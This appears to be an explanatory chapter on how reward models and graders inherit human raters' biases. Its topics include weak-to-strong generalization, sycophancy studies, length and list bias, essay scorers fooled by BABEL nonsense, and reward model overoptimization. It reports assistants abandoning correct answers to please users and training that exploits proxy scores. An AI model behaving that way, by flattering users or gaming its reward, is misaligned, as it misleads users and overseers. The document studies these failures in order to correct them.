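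Zhang's programs and GPT-2 had to learn the moves or the facts from fallible sources. But a reward model starts from a language model that may already be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, so raters may only have to bring out this ability. Even a mistaken prediction doesn't prove that a network lacks the right answer. The later program Maia-2 takes a player's rating as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the engine's best move at higher ones.

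Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much a strong model can gain from a weak supervisor. They worked at OpenAI and were concerned that people will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In their experiments, a small model stood in for the people. They trained it on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. A larger model, the student, then learned from these labels alone. To see what the student could have achieved, they also trained a copy of it on the correct answers. The performance gap recovered is

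(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct answers − supervisor)

In one experiment, an old image classifier labeled 56.6% of photographs correctly. A stronger model scored 64.2% when trained on the old classifier's labels and 74.9% when trained on the correct ones. With the old classifier's labels, the stronger model therefore recovered (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or 42%, of the gap between the old classifier's score and its own score with correct labels. This measure is 0% when the stronger model does no better than the old classifier and 100% when it does as well as it would with correct labels.

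The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which needed about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when the two models were closer in size. Using a series of models, each labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, improved the results.

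Reward modelling gave by far the worst results. Burns and colleagues used comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. Training a series of progressively larger models did not help. Recovery rose by 10 to 20 percentage points if the student first learned to reproduce the chatbot answers without seeing which ones raters preferred. It reached 30% to 40% if the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, but they needed the correct labels to find that moment. Burns and colleagues could not explain these results. Perhaps preferences between chatbot answers mix accuracy, tone and taste, so the student has no ready-made standard for the weak labels to bring out.

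The "correct" labels for this task were also the raters' choices. A student that recovered the whole gap would predict those choices as well as a model trained on them directly, including any shared errors. The experiment measures how well a student can recover the raters' standard from a poor copy of it, but not whether a reward model can judge better than the raters.

### Eleven weights and billions of weights

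With unlimited data, a student with enough capacity would learn to reproduce its supervisor's labels exactly, including the mistakes, and would recover none of the gap. Goldberg's models had too few weights to copy most of the psychologists' lapses. If a psychologist's 861 ratings had been pure noise, a formula with 11 weights would have reproduced on average 11/861, or 1.3%, of their variation. With the 33 ratings used in one of Goldberg's analyses, it would have reproduced a third. A network with more weights than labels can reproduce all of the variation.

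A weighted sum also leaves out most of a psychologist's beliefs about particular combinations of test scores, whereas a large network can learn them, including both the valid insights and the habitual mistakes.

Burns and colleagues saw students learn their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, well before the student finished its first pass through the training examples. Memorizing individual labels can't explain the fall, because the student hadn't yet seen any example twice. It was getting better at predicting the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.

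Early stopping means ending training before this happens. Stopping at the peak would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 in reward modelling. But only someone with the correct answers can see where the peak is. When Burns and colleagues chose the stopping point by comparing the model's answers on new examples with the supervisor's labels, they got only about a third of the benefit on the language tasks.

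A confidence loss is a term added to the training objective that strengthens the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. It doesn't require correct answers. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method relies on the student being right in most of its confident disagreements. It slightly harmed smaller students, and on some tasks it helped little or reduced performance.

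Larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty learning the errors of other, smaller models, at least from limited data.

A network can also keep useful information after it has learned to copy mistakes. *Complexity Induction* (2026) describes research in which networks memorized wrong labels, but probes of their inner layers, like those that Mukherjee and Sitaram fitted to LLM graders, still predicted new cases well. Burns and colleagues found something similar on a subset of the language tasks, where a probe fitted to correct answers was right 72% of the time on the original network and 78% of the time on a student trained on weak labels. This method only helps when there are correct answers to fit the probe to.

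### Errors that a learner can predict

Burns and colleagues suspected that a student's success depends on how easily it can predict its supervisor's errors, and tested this with science questions. A language model turned each question into a long list of numbers. The supervisor was a weighted sum of only the first part of the list, and the student was a weighted sum of all of it. The student could copy the supervisor by ignoring the extra numbers, and it did hardly any better than the supervisor.

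They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped enough at random to restore the original error rate. The student became much more accurate than these labels. When they instead added random errors to one supervisor's own labels, the student returned to about that supervisor's original accuracy, so it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Both models in this test were weighted sums, which shows that a low-capacity model can still copy a judge's errors when they come from badly chosen weights. Goldberg's models kept the psychologists' poor weights for the same reason.

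In an extreme version, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's opinion to each question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct". Students could then copy the supervisor without any skill, and they recovered only 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original questions. Even with the confidence loss, they recovered less than 5%.

Random errors sometimes do more harm than systematic ones. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compared the two on medical images, using labels from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical pictures and text. It measured the chance that a trained student ranks a case with a given condition above one without it. On tissue samples, where 27% of the labels were wrong, BiomedCLIP's errors lowered this chance by 9 to 11 percentage points more than the same number of random errors. On skin lesions, the difference was about 19 points when the student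 also had up to 100 correct labels, and 7.5 points when it had 1,000. But on chest X-rays, students did 3 to 4 points better with BiomedCLIP's errors than with random ones. Perhaps those errors fell mostly on borderline images, so that even a wrong label carried some information.

Some systematic errors do almost no harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fitted reward models to ratings with more than two levels. Random errors in the ratings made the models steadily worse, but shifting the ratings systematically barely affected the models' performance on clean data. A uniform shift, such as a judge scoring everybody ten points too high, doesn't change the ranking.

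*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) later repeated the experiment with multi-step tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website. Students again did better than their supervisors, and recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of a model trained on expert examples. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyzed mathematically what happens when a strong model corrects the weak labels before learning from them. This can remove much of the labels' bias, but some error remains if the weak labels are too far from the truth.

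Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for two reasons. Their student models had been trained on a great deal of human writing, which may have contained answers to many of the questions. The students had also never learned to predict a small model's mistakes. This second advantage disappears when the supervisors are human. A language model trained on human writing has had many chances to learn what people believe and what impresses them, so it may find raters' mistakes much easier to copy than a small model's. Burns and colleagues proposed checking this by having third-graders supervise the strongest models.

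## Length and flattery as errors that raters share

Burns and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's labels drops the random errors and keeps the ones it can predict. Human raters may also make predictable errors based on an answer's surface features. Two likely ones are choosing an answer because it is longer and choosing it because it agrees with the person who asked.

Researchers call the second tendency sycophancy when an AI system has it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, give an example in which GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user doubted this and asked whether it was sure, GPT-4 apologized and changed its answer to India. Another assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. All five assistants studied showed some form of this behavior.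 Because all five had learned from human feedback, Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the raters' choices.

### What raters reward

Goldberg had explained psychologists' ratings with 11 test scores. Sharma and colleagues similarly explained raters' choices with 23 features of the answers. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, which was more empathetic, which better matched the user's views, and so on. Each feature was 1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if neither did. They then fitted a weight for each feature, using the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of the features in place of the difference between two reward-model scores. This sum predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs. A reward model with 52 billion weights, trained on the same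 data, predicted about 72%.

Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice, though not always the best. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

A regression like this can only find preferences for features that somebody thought to include. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead derived the features from the data in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They used a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then trained a small network to describe these differences using 32 features, only about four of which applied to a typical pair. Another language model read examples and described each feature in words, and the researchers kept only the descriptions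 that also fitted new pairs. Finally, they regressed raters' choices on each feature and the difference in word count, so that a preference for longer answers would not be mistaken for a preference for the feature.

The table gives some of the results for four groups of raters: crowdworkers hired by Anthropic, visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, Reddit users, and the raters in Community Alignment, a set of comparisons from five countries. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers.

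| Raters | Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Offers encouragement or anecdotes instead of practical guidance | +10 |
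| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

Some of these preferences vary between groups of raters. Reddit and Chatbot Arena users favored answers with jokes, while Anthropic's raters disfavored them, so mixing groups may cancel that preference. Nearly every group favored direct answers and structured formatting, so mixing groups would not remove a preference for lists.

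The regressions do not show which preferences are mistakes. Raters who mark down uncertainty may be penalizing evasive answers or rewarding false confidence. Movva and colleagues point to earlier findings that training on Anthropic's comparisons makes models more overconfident. The Community Alignment raters may have marked down sustainability because the advice was irrelevant, rather than out of hostility to environmentalism. Three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left, and in the examples that Movva and colleagues read, the user had asked about something else. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it.

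Movva and colleagues held length constant, but others have measured how well it predicts raters' choices. On a scale where .50 is chance, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that length alone predicted the human labels at .62 in MT-Bench, .59 in Chatbot Arena and .49 in Anthropic's comparisons. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes with simple predictors that used only the surface form of the answers. Good answers often contain more, so raters could produce figures like these without ever considering length.

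### When agreeing with the user is right

Agreement is also ambiguous, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore judged both how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. An LLM grader did this for about 42,000 examples from three sets of human comparisons. (On a test set, its verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time.)

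| | Chosen answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Chosen answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, raters chose it 59% of the time in the first two sets and 52% in the third. This weak preference is similar in size to the one Sharma and colleagues found.

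Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the theory that raters teach models to flatter. For valid factual claims, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 14.5 percentage points in Anthropic's data and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. But Chatbot Arena's visitors favored agreement even more, by 23.4 points, when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. For these claims, Anthropic's raters favored agreement by only 3.4 points, and Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena's visitors were real users, and people who ask for advice about a quarrel may not want to hear that they are in the wrong.

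A model that can't detect when users are wrong can learn to reward agreement, even when raters judge well. Suppose that users are right in 80 of 100 conversations. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 70 of those 80 and the correcting answer in 15 of the other 20. They have judged well in both cases, but the agreeing answer has won 75 times out of 100.

Raters can also choose a flattering answer because it fooled them. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a language model write answers that convincingly agreed with each one, using a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers then compared these answers with truthful ones that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the answers that agreed did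 not flatter them. They also could not check facts online, which would presumably have helped.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 learned partly from human choices and partly from AI judgments. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the flattering answer above the truthful explanation 45% of the time. When the truthful answer corrected the user without explaining why, the flattering answer scored higher in 95% of all cases. That comparison mixes a preference for flattery with a preference for fuller answers, so the 45% figure is better evidence about flattery.

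Sycophancy has sources besides raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

### Does the model exaggerate the preference?

A model fitted to raters' choices could copy a mild preference, strengthen it or even reverse it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested this with pairs of answers meant to differ in only one respect: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They used 100 questions for each.

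GPT-4o made each pair by rewriting an answer to add the feature, then rewriting that version to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions is fairer than comparing one of them with the original, because any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most were paid online participants, but the researchers judged the vague answers themselves because the questions required expertise. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, scored the same pairs, and three LLM graders judged them.

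How closely the reward models matched people's choices depended on the feature. The models scored the answer with lists higher 89.5% of the time, about as often as people chose it, and they favored flattery slightly less than people did. But they scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time, while people chose it only 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%.

The LLM graders had a larger problem with flattery, choosing the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with such a grader could therefore make a model more sycophantic than the raters would have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a related risk by training a small model with LLM graders whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. The model's inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points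 higher than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Values picked at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, but this figure is hard to interpret because the people often disagreed with each other. Their agreement statistics imply that all three people made the same choice on only 14 (16%) of the 89 length pairs that had a majority. Three coin tosses come out the same 25% of the time, though the comparison is inexact because a dissenting vote could also be a "tie". Such a narrow majority is weak evidence about any one pair, but the rates across all the pairs are still informative.

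Comparing a model with its training data can also make it seem to exaggerate raters' preference for lists when it doesn't. In a sample of that data, when only one of the two answers had lists, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. A model that copied this preference exactly would give lists a bonus of about 0.64 points. If two answers differed in nothing else, that bonus would make the structured answer win every time. People, too, choose lists far more often in the controlled pairs than in ordinary ones, where differences in content also affect the choice.

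### Credit for the wrong cue

The results for length are harder to explain as copying, because the models favored length even though people disliked it. A model can learn such a preference when two cues usually occur together and it measures one of them badly.

Suppose that raters give an answer 1 point for each standard deviation of useful detail and subtract 0.2 points for each standard deviation of length, because they dislike padding. Longer answers usually contain more detail, so suppose also that the correlation is .5. A formula that predicts the raters' scores from length alone would give length a positive weight, .5 × 1 − 0.2 = +0.3, even though the raters penalize it.

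Most models can measure detail to some extent. If the measurement contains as much error as true variation, regression gives detail a weight of 0.43 and length a weight of +0.09, because length stands in for the detail that the model fails to detect. Length's weight is −0.2 only if the model measures detail perfectly. Hiding applicants' names from a formula causes the same problem, since the formula then puts part of the penalty on birthplace.

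Testing on more comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because length helps to predict detail in ordinary answers. The mistake appears only when somebody adds words without adding detail. Researchers can do this to create controlled pairs, and a chatbot may learn to do the same if its training rewards high scores.

This explanation fits some of what Bharadwaj and colleagues found. Raters in the training sample had chosen the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time, perhaps because experts' answers contain both jargon and sound information. The models' 47.5% is closer to that figure than to the 20.9% for people who judged jargon in isolation. But length had about the same correlation with people's choices in the training sample as in the controlled pairs, so a simple imbalance in the labels can't explain why the models favored longer answers.

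The pairs may be part of the reason. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, a short answer says that exercise is good for the heart. The longer version adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. The reward models may have been rewarding this extra information rather than the wordiness. People who had to write a detailed justification for each choice may also have penalized wordiness more than the raters who supplied the training data did.

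### Training a chatbot on length alone

Even a modest preference for length can dominate training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used three sets of comparisons to train language models with 7 billion weights to produce answers that scored well with a reward model. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on a technical website, and RLCD contains pairs of answers by a language model that was told to write one good answer and one bad one.

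In all three, the answers got longer and the scores went up. To separate the two effects, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length and compared the scores before and after training within each group. An improvement that came only from longer answers would disappear in this comparison.

They also trained models without a reward model, giving points only for how close an answer came to a target length. LLM graders then compared each model's answers with those it had produced before this training. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

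| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training with the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the higher score not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, trained with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, trained only on length | 56% | 59% | 64% |

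On WebGPT, the only one of the three datasets with human labels, longer answers accounted for nearly all of the gain in score. Length explained less of the gain on Stack, where answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

The length-only models won about as often as the others, which suggests that the reward models had contributed little beyond length. Even if the graders also favored length, that wouldn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a penalty for straying too far from the starting model ruled out empty repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to write longer answers.

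These were small models with weak reward models, and the one for WebGPT predicted only 61.5% of human choices. Newer graders may be better. Chen and colleagues mention a 2026 audit of 21 LLM graders, with about 541,000 judgments, that found almost no bias toward length. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose three LLM graders differed from people most on length and vagueness. Chen and colleagues suggest that the test labels are often the problem, because length can predict them even if the grader is not biased.

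### Subtracting a known bias

Some length and warmth are desirable, because complicated questions need longer answers and users should be told when they are right. Raters' tastes also differ: Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to lists, although most prefer lists. A developer who has measured a preference can decide how much of it to keep.

The simplest correction is to subtract points for length during training. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed on two of the three datasets because the scores stopped improving. On the third, RLCD, the average length fell from 94 tokens to 72, but the model won only 44% of comparisons with the uncorrected one. Rescaling the rewards to keep them in a steady range worked better on WebGPT, where it cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128 with no detectable loss in quality (the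 shorter answers won 49% of the time). On the other two datasets, the model trained this way lost more clearly, with win rates of 46% and 41%.

They also tried to correct the reward models by balancing the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This reduced the correlation between score and length from .72 to −.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Adding artificial comparisons, a form of data augmentation, halved the correlation to .35, with accuracy at 62.5%.

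A model's measured accuracy can drop without the model getting worse, because the test labels may reflect the raters' preference for length, just as the panel at St George's had the same bias as its program. In the WebGPT case, though, the balanced model's accuracy fell so low that the model had probably lost useful information as well.

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data in a more targeted way. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep rejecting that answer. This required 500 to 1,000 new comparisons for each feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

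| Feature | How often the models chose it | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The correction clearly helped with vagueness and jargon, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. For lists and flattery, it may have reduced agreement with people, although the intervals for both changes include zero. The models had not favored either feature more than people did, so by that standard there was nothing to correct. Every new comparison also trained them to penalize the feature, even when a list would have suited the question.

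Correcting the labels can take very little work. In many of the Chatbot Arena comparisons where one answer refused a harmful request, visitors had voted for the answer that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test (where guessing would give 25%) rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tests. They had no outcome data to justify the reversals and relied on their own judgment that the voters were wrong. Most developers would probably make the same decision, but it would be harder for a preference such as optimism.

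Other corrections don't change the raters' labels. Sharma and colleagues began the conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored with a request for truthful answers. The model then selected fewer sycophantic answers, though still more than an ideal grader would have. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained a grader to write its reasons along with each verdict. They report that it picked up less bias from the data in an artificial test and was more accurate than an ordinary reward model on creative writing (72.4% versus 69.4%).

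A correction for length bias can also go too far. RewardBench pairs each better answer with a worse one that is at least as long, so that length doesn't reveal which is right. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer was then correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a grader could score above chance by preferring brevity.

Besides ignoring irrelevant features, a good grader has to notice relevant ones. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims, and people judged whether each edit left the claim's accuracy unchanged or made it overreach the evidence. At a setting where seven LLM graders kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that made claims overreach. They were worse at noticing edits that made a claim more forceful, such as removing a "may", than edits that made it cover more cases. A developer who removed every known surface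 bias from these graders could still end up rewarding overconfidence.

The right amount to subtract depends on the feature. For padding, a developer can aim for the rate at which people choose it when nothing else differs, about a third in the controlled pairs. This doesn't work for flattery, because people chose the flattering answer about half the time and may have been wrong to do so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting the training data by whether the user's claim is valid, then rebalancing it so that agreement earns less reward where the user needs correcting. Somebody then has to check the claims, which takes more work than asking raters which answer they prefer.

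## Essay scorers and reward models as targets of optimization

Goldberg fitted his formulas after the 861 patients had filled in their questionnaires, so nobody could have changed an answer to suit a formula. Students who know how a program grades essays can write to suit the program, and training adjusts a chatbot until its answers score well with the reward model. Either may score higher without getting better at the task. A validity coefficient measured when nobody was trying to raise the score can therefore fall once somebody tries.

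### Grading essays by counting

In the 1960s Ellis Page wrote Project Essay Grade, a program that graded student essays. According to Open Oregon's *Robo-Grader*, Page used "trin" for an intrinsic quality that matters to a human judge, such as good word choice, and "prox" for a countable feature that correlates with a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. He used proxes because computers of the time could not measure trins.

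He fitted weights for thirty proxes to expert raters' grades, which made his program a model of the judge. Some proxes were nearly useless by themselves. Average sentence length and having a title each correlated at only .04 with the grades. Together, the thirty proxes correlated at .71 with the grades on the first set of essays and again on a second set. In the lens model equation, this figure would be *Rs*, the predictability of the judge.

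Education Week (1995) described a later version of the program. Researchers had 1,314 essays from an exam that 33 American states used to license teachers, and at least two people had graded each essay. The researchers used 1,014 of the essays to adjust the program. Raters tend to give longer essays higher grades, so length helps predict an essay's grade.

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, has a similar program called e-rater, which also uses length as one of its major proxies. In 2012 Mark Shermis, a dean at the University of Akron, claimed that several such programs graded essays as well as expert raters. Perelman (2024), a critic of machine scoring, quotes the university's press release as announcing "virtually identical levels of accuracy". But "accuracy" here meant agreement with human graders, including any mistakes they made.

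If students who think clearly also tend to write long and fluent essays, a program can predict how well a student will do on a later essay graded by people without assessing the student's thinking. Many people think that a program that counts grammatical errors can never make this prediction, because it can't assess the quality of thinking. *Why Bother with Research When We Have Common Sense?* (Bridgeman, 2012) treats this view as an example of common sense that research may contradict. But the prediction works only as long as clear thinking and long, fluent writing go together, and a student can learn to write at length without thinking more clearly.

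### Nonsense that scored well

Perelman's BABEL Generator writes meaningless essays full of the features that essay scorers reward. A sample on his *BABEL Generator* page contains the question "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" He submitted 19 pairs of these essays to Score It Now, an ETS service that replicates the GRE writing test, and e-rater gave them between 4 and 6 points out of 6. Because e-rater accepted up to 1,000 words, he made some essays longer by generating two from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together at random.

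ETS had looked for such weaknesses itself. An annotated bibliography from NCTE, the American association of English teachers, lists a 2001 study in which Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writing specialists, linguists and software experts to trick e-rater. The bibliography also includes an argument that machine scoring may teach students that surface features matter more than content, which would be harmful even if nobody tried to cheat.

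ETS researchers responded to Perelman by building a detector for BABEL essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) reported in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that a scoring system could flag these essays without any adverse effect on a large set of essays written in good faith. They added that BABEL was "just one type of gaming strategy" and that developers should make their programs measure more of the qualities of good writing. They later received a patent on the detector (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023).

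In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman replies that detecting BABEL essays solves a problem that does not exist, because no student could use his generator in an examination. He built it to demonstrate that students could insert the right proxies into any paper, even an incoherent one. His reply is fair, because a detector trained on BABEL's output might not catch a student who memorizes a few grand sentences. But 38 machine-written essays can't show how many points a real student would gain that way, or how many students try.

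As another safeguard on the GRE itself, ETS used e-rater only to check a human grade, with a threshold for how far the two could differ. An essay written to score well with e-rater would therefore also have needed a good grade from a human reader.

High overall agreement between human and machine scores can hide differences between groups, so Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) compared the scores by gender, ethnicity and country in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*. On an earlier version of the GRE, e-rater's average scores for some demographic groups differed notably from the human averages. ETS's researchers found that the same threshold kept these differences from harming test takers' final scores.

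A program that relies on proxies can produce such gaps even when nobody is gaming it. Suppose essays that are 100 words longer get half a point more from human raters on average, and one group of students has learned to write 100 words more than others at the same quality. A program that scored on length alone would overrate that group by half a point. But a gap between machine and human scores doesn't show which is wrong, because raters may mark down a group's style unfairly.

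Developers now train language models to score essays. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained one, XLNet, on persuasive student essays. It agreed strongly with human scores on three measures. They then looked for score differences by gender, ethnicity and whether students were still learning English. A model that processes whole sentences should be harder to fool with BABEL's prose than a program that counts words. But it still learns from human grades, and its high agreement with them was measured on essays that students wrote before the scorer existed.

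### A large model in the raters' place

A student might try a handful of tricks on an essay scorer, but a chatbot in training may produce many thousands of answers and shift a little toward whichever ones score well. Overoptimization happens when the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality of a huge number of answers, which would take too many human judgments.

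*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights, taken from the InstructGPT project, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer always marked as better, so the labels contained no noise. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion weights. The researchers then optimized for higher proxy scores and recorded how the gold scores changed.

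They did this in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers from a language model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. For both, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the final answers had drifted from the original model's. The divergence is zero when every answer is as probable as before and grows as the probabilities change. For best-of-*n*, it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

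With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: *d* (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d* (α − β log *d*)

Quality rises at first, when α dominates, and falls later as the effect of β grows. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β, so halving β doubles both the best gain and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

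Larger proxies had a smaller β and therefore a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Using 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going over the same 2,000 four times did not. A language model with 6 billion weights started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from optimization, but its quality peaked after about the same amount of drift.

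One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million weights gave its highest score to "A sponge" out of 10 answers, to a rambling answer about a tornado out of 100, and to a pothole, described as "a structural vulnerability", out of 30,000. The gold scores for the three answers were .48, −.34 and .55.

The gold model thus scored "pothole" higher than "sponge", so its scores are a poor guide to the right answer to a riddle. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the mismatch between what raters choose and what people want. The design measures only the errors that a proxy adds to those of its rater, and when the labels are noise-free, these added errors come from the proxy's limited size and training data. If human raters also share errors, a developer may pass the peak in true quality earlier than these curves suggest.

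### Choosing the best of sixteen

It may seem obvious that chasing an imperfect score must eventually do harm, but some simple arithmetic shows that it need not.

Suppose that the quality of a chatbot's answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 random answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing with a perfect proxy gains 1.77. If the proxy is also normally distributed and its correlation with quality (its validity) is .6, the answer with the highest proxy score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, but only .6 × 1.77, or 1.06, above the mean in quality. The rest of the apparent gain is error that happened to be favourable. To gain 1.77 in quality with this proxy, the developer would have to choose from about 370 answers.

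In this case, expected quality always rises with the proxy score, because quality equals .6 times the proxy score plus a remainder that is unrelated to the proxy. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this result for error that is normal and independent of quality. Selecting for a higher proxy score then raises expected quality and expected error in proportion to their variances. They conclude that the decline in quality in their experiments must have another cause.

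One possible cause is heavy-tailed error, in which huge mistakes are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. The last column of the table assumes a proxy that is perfect except that it enormously overrates one answer in 1,000, regardless of that answer's quality. The figures are the average quality of the chosen answer, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Answers to choose from | Perfect proxy | Normal error, correlation .6 | One answer in 1,000 hugely overrated |
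|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.37 |

With 16 answers to choose from, the proxy that makes rare huge mistakes is almost perfect and far better than the one with normal error. With 1,000, it is worse than the other proxy, because the set usually includes an answer it overrates, and that answer is chosen whatever its quality. Ordinary accuracy tests would have favoured the proxy with rare huge mistakes, since a random pair of answers rarely includes one of them.

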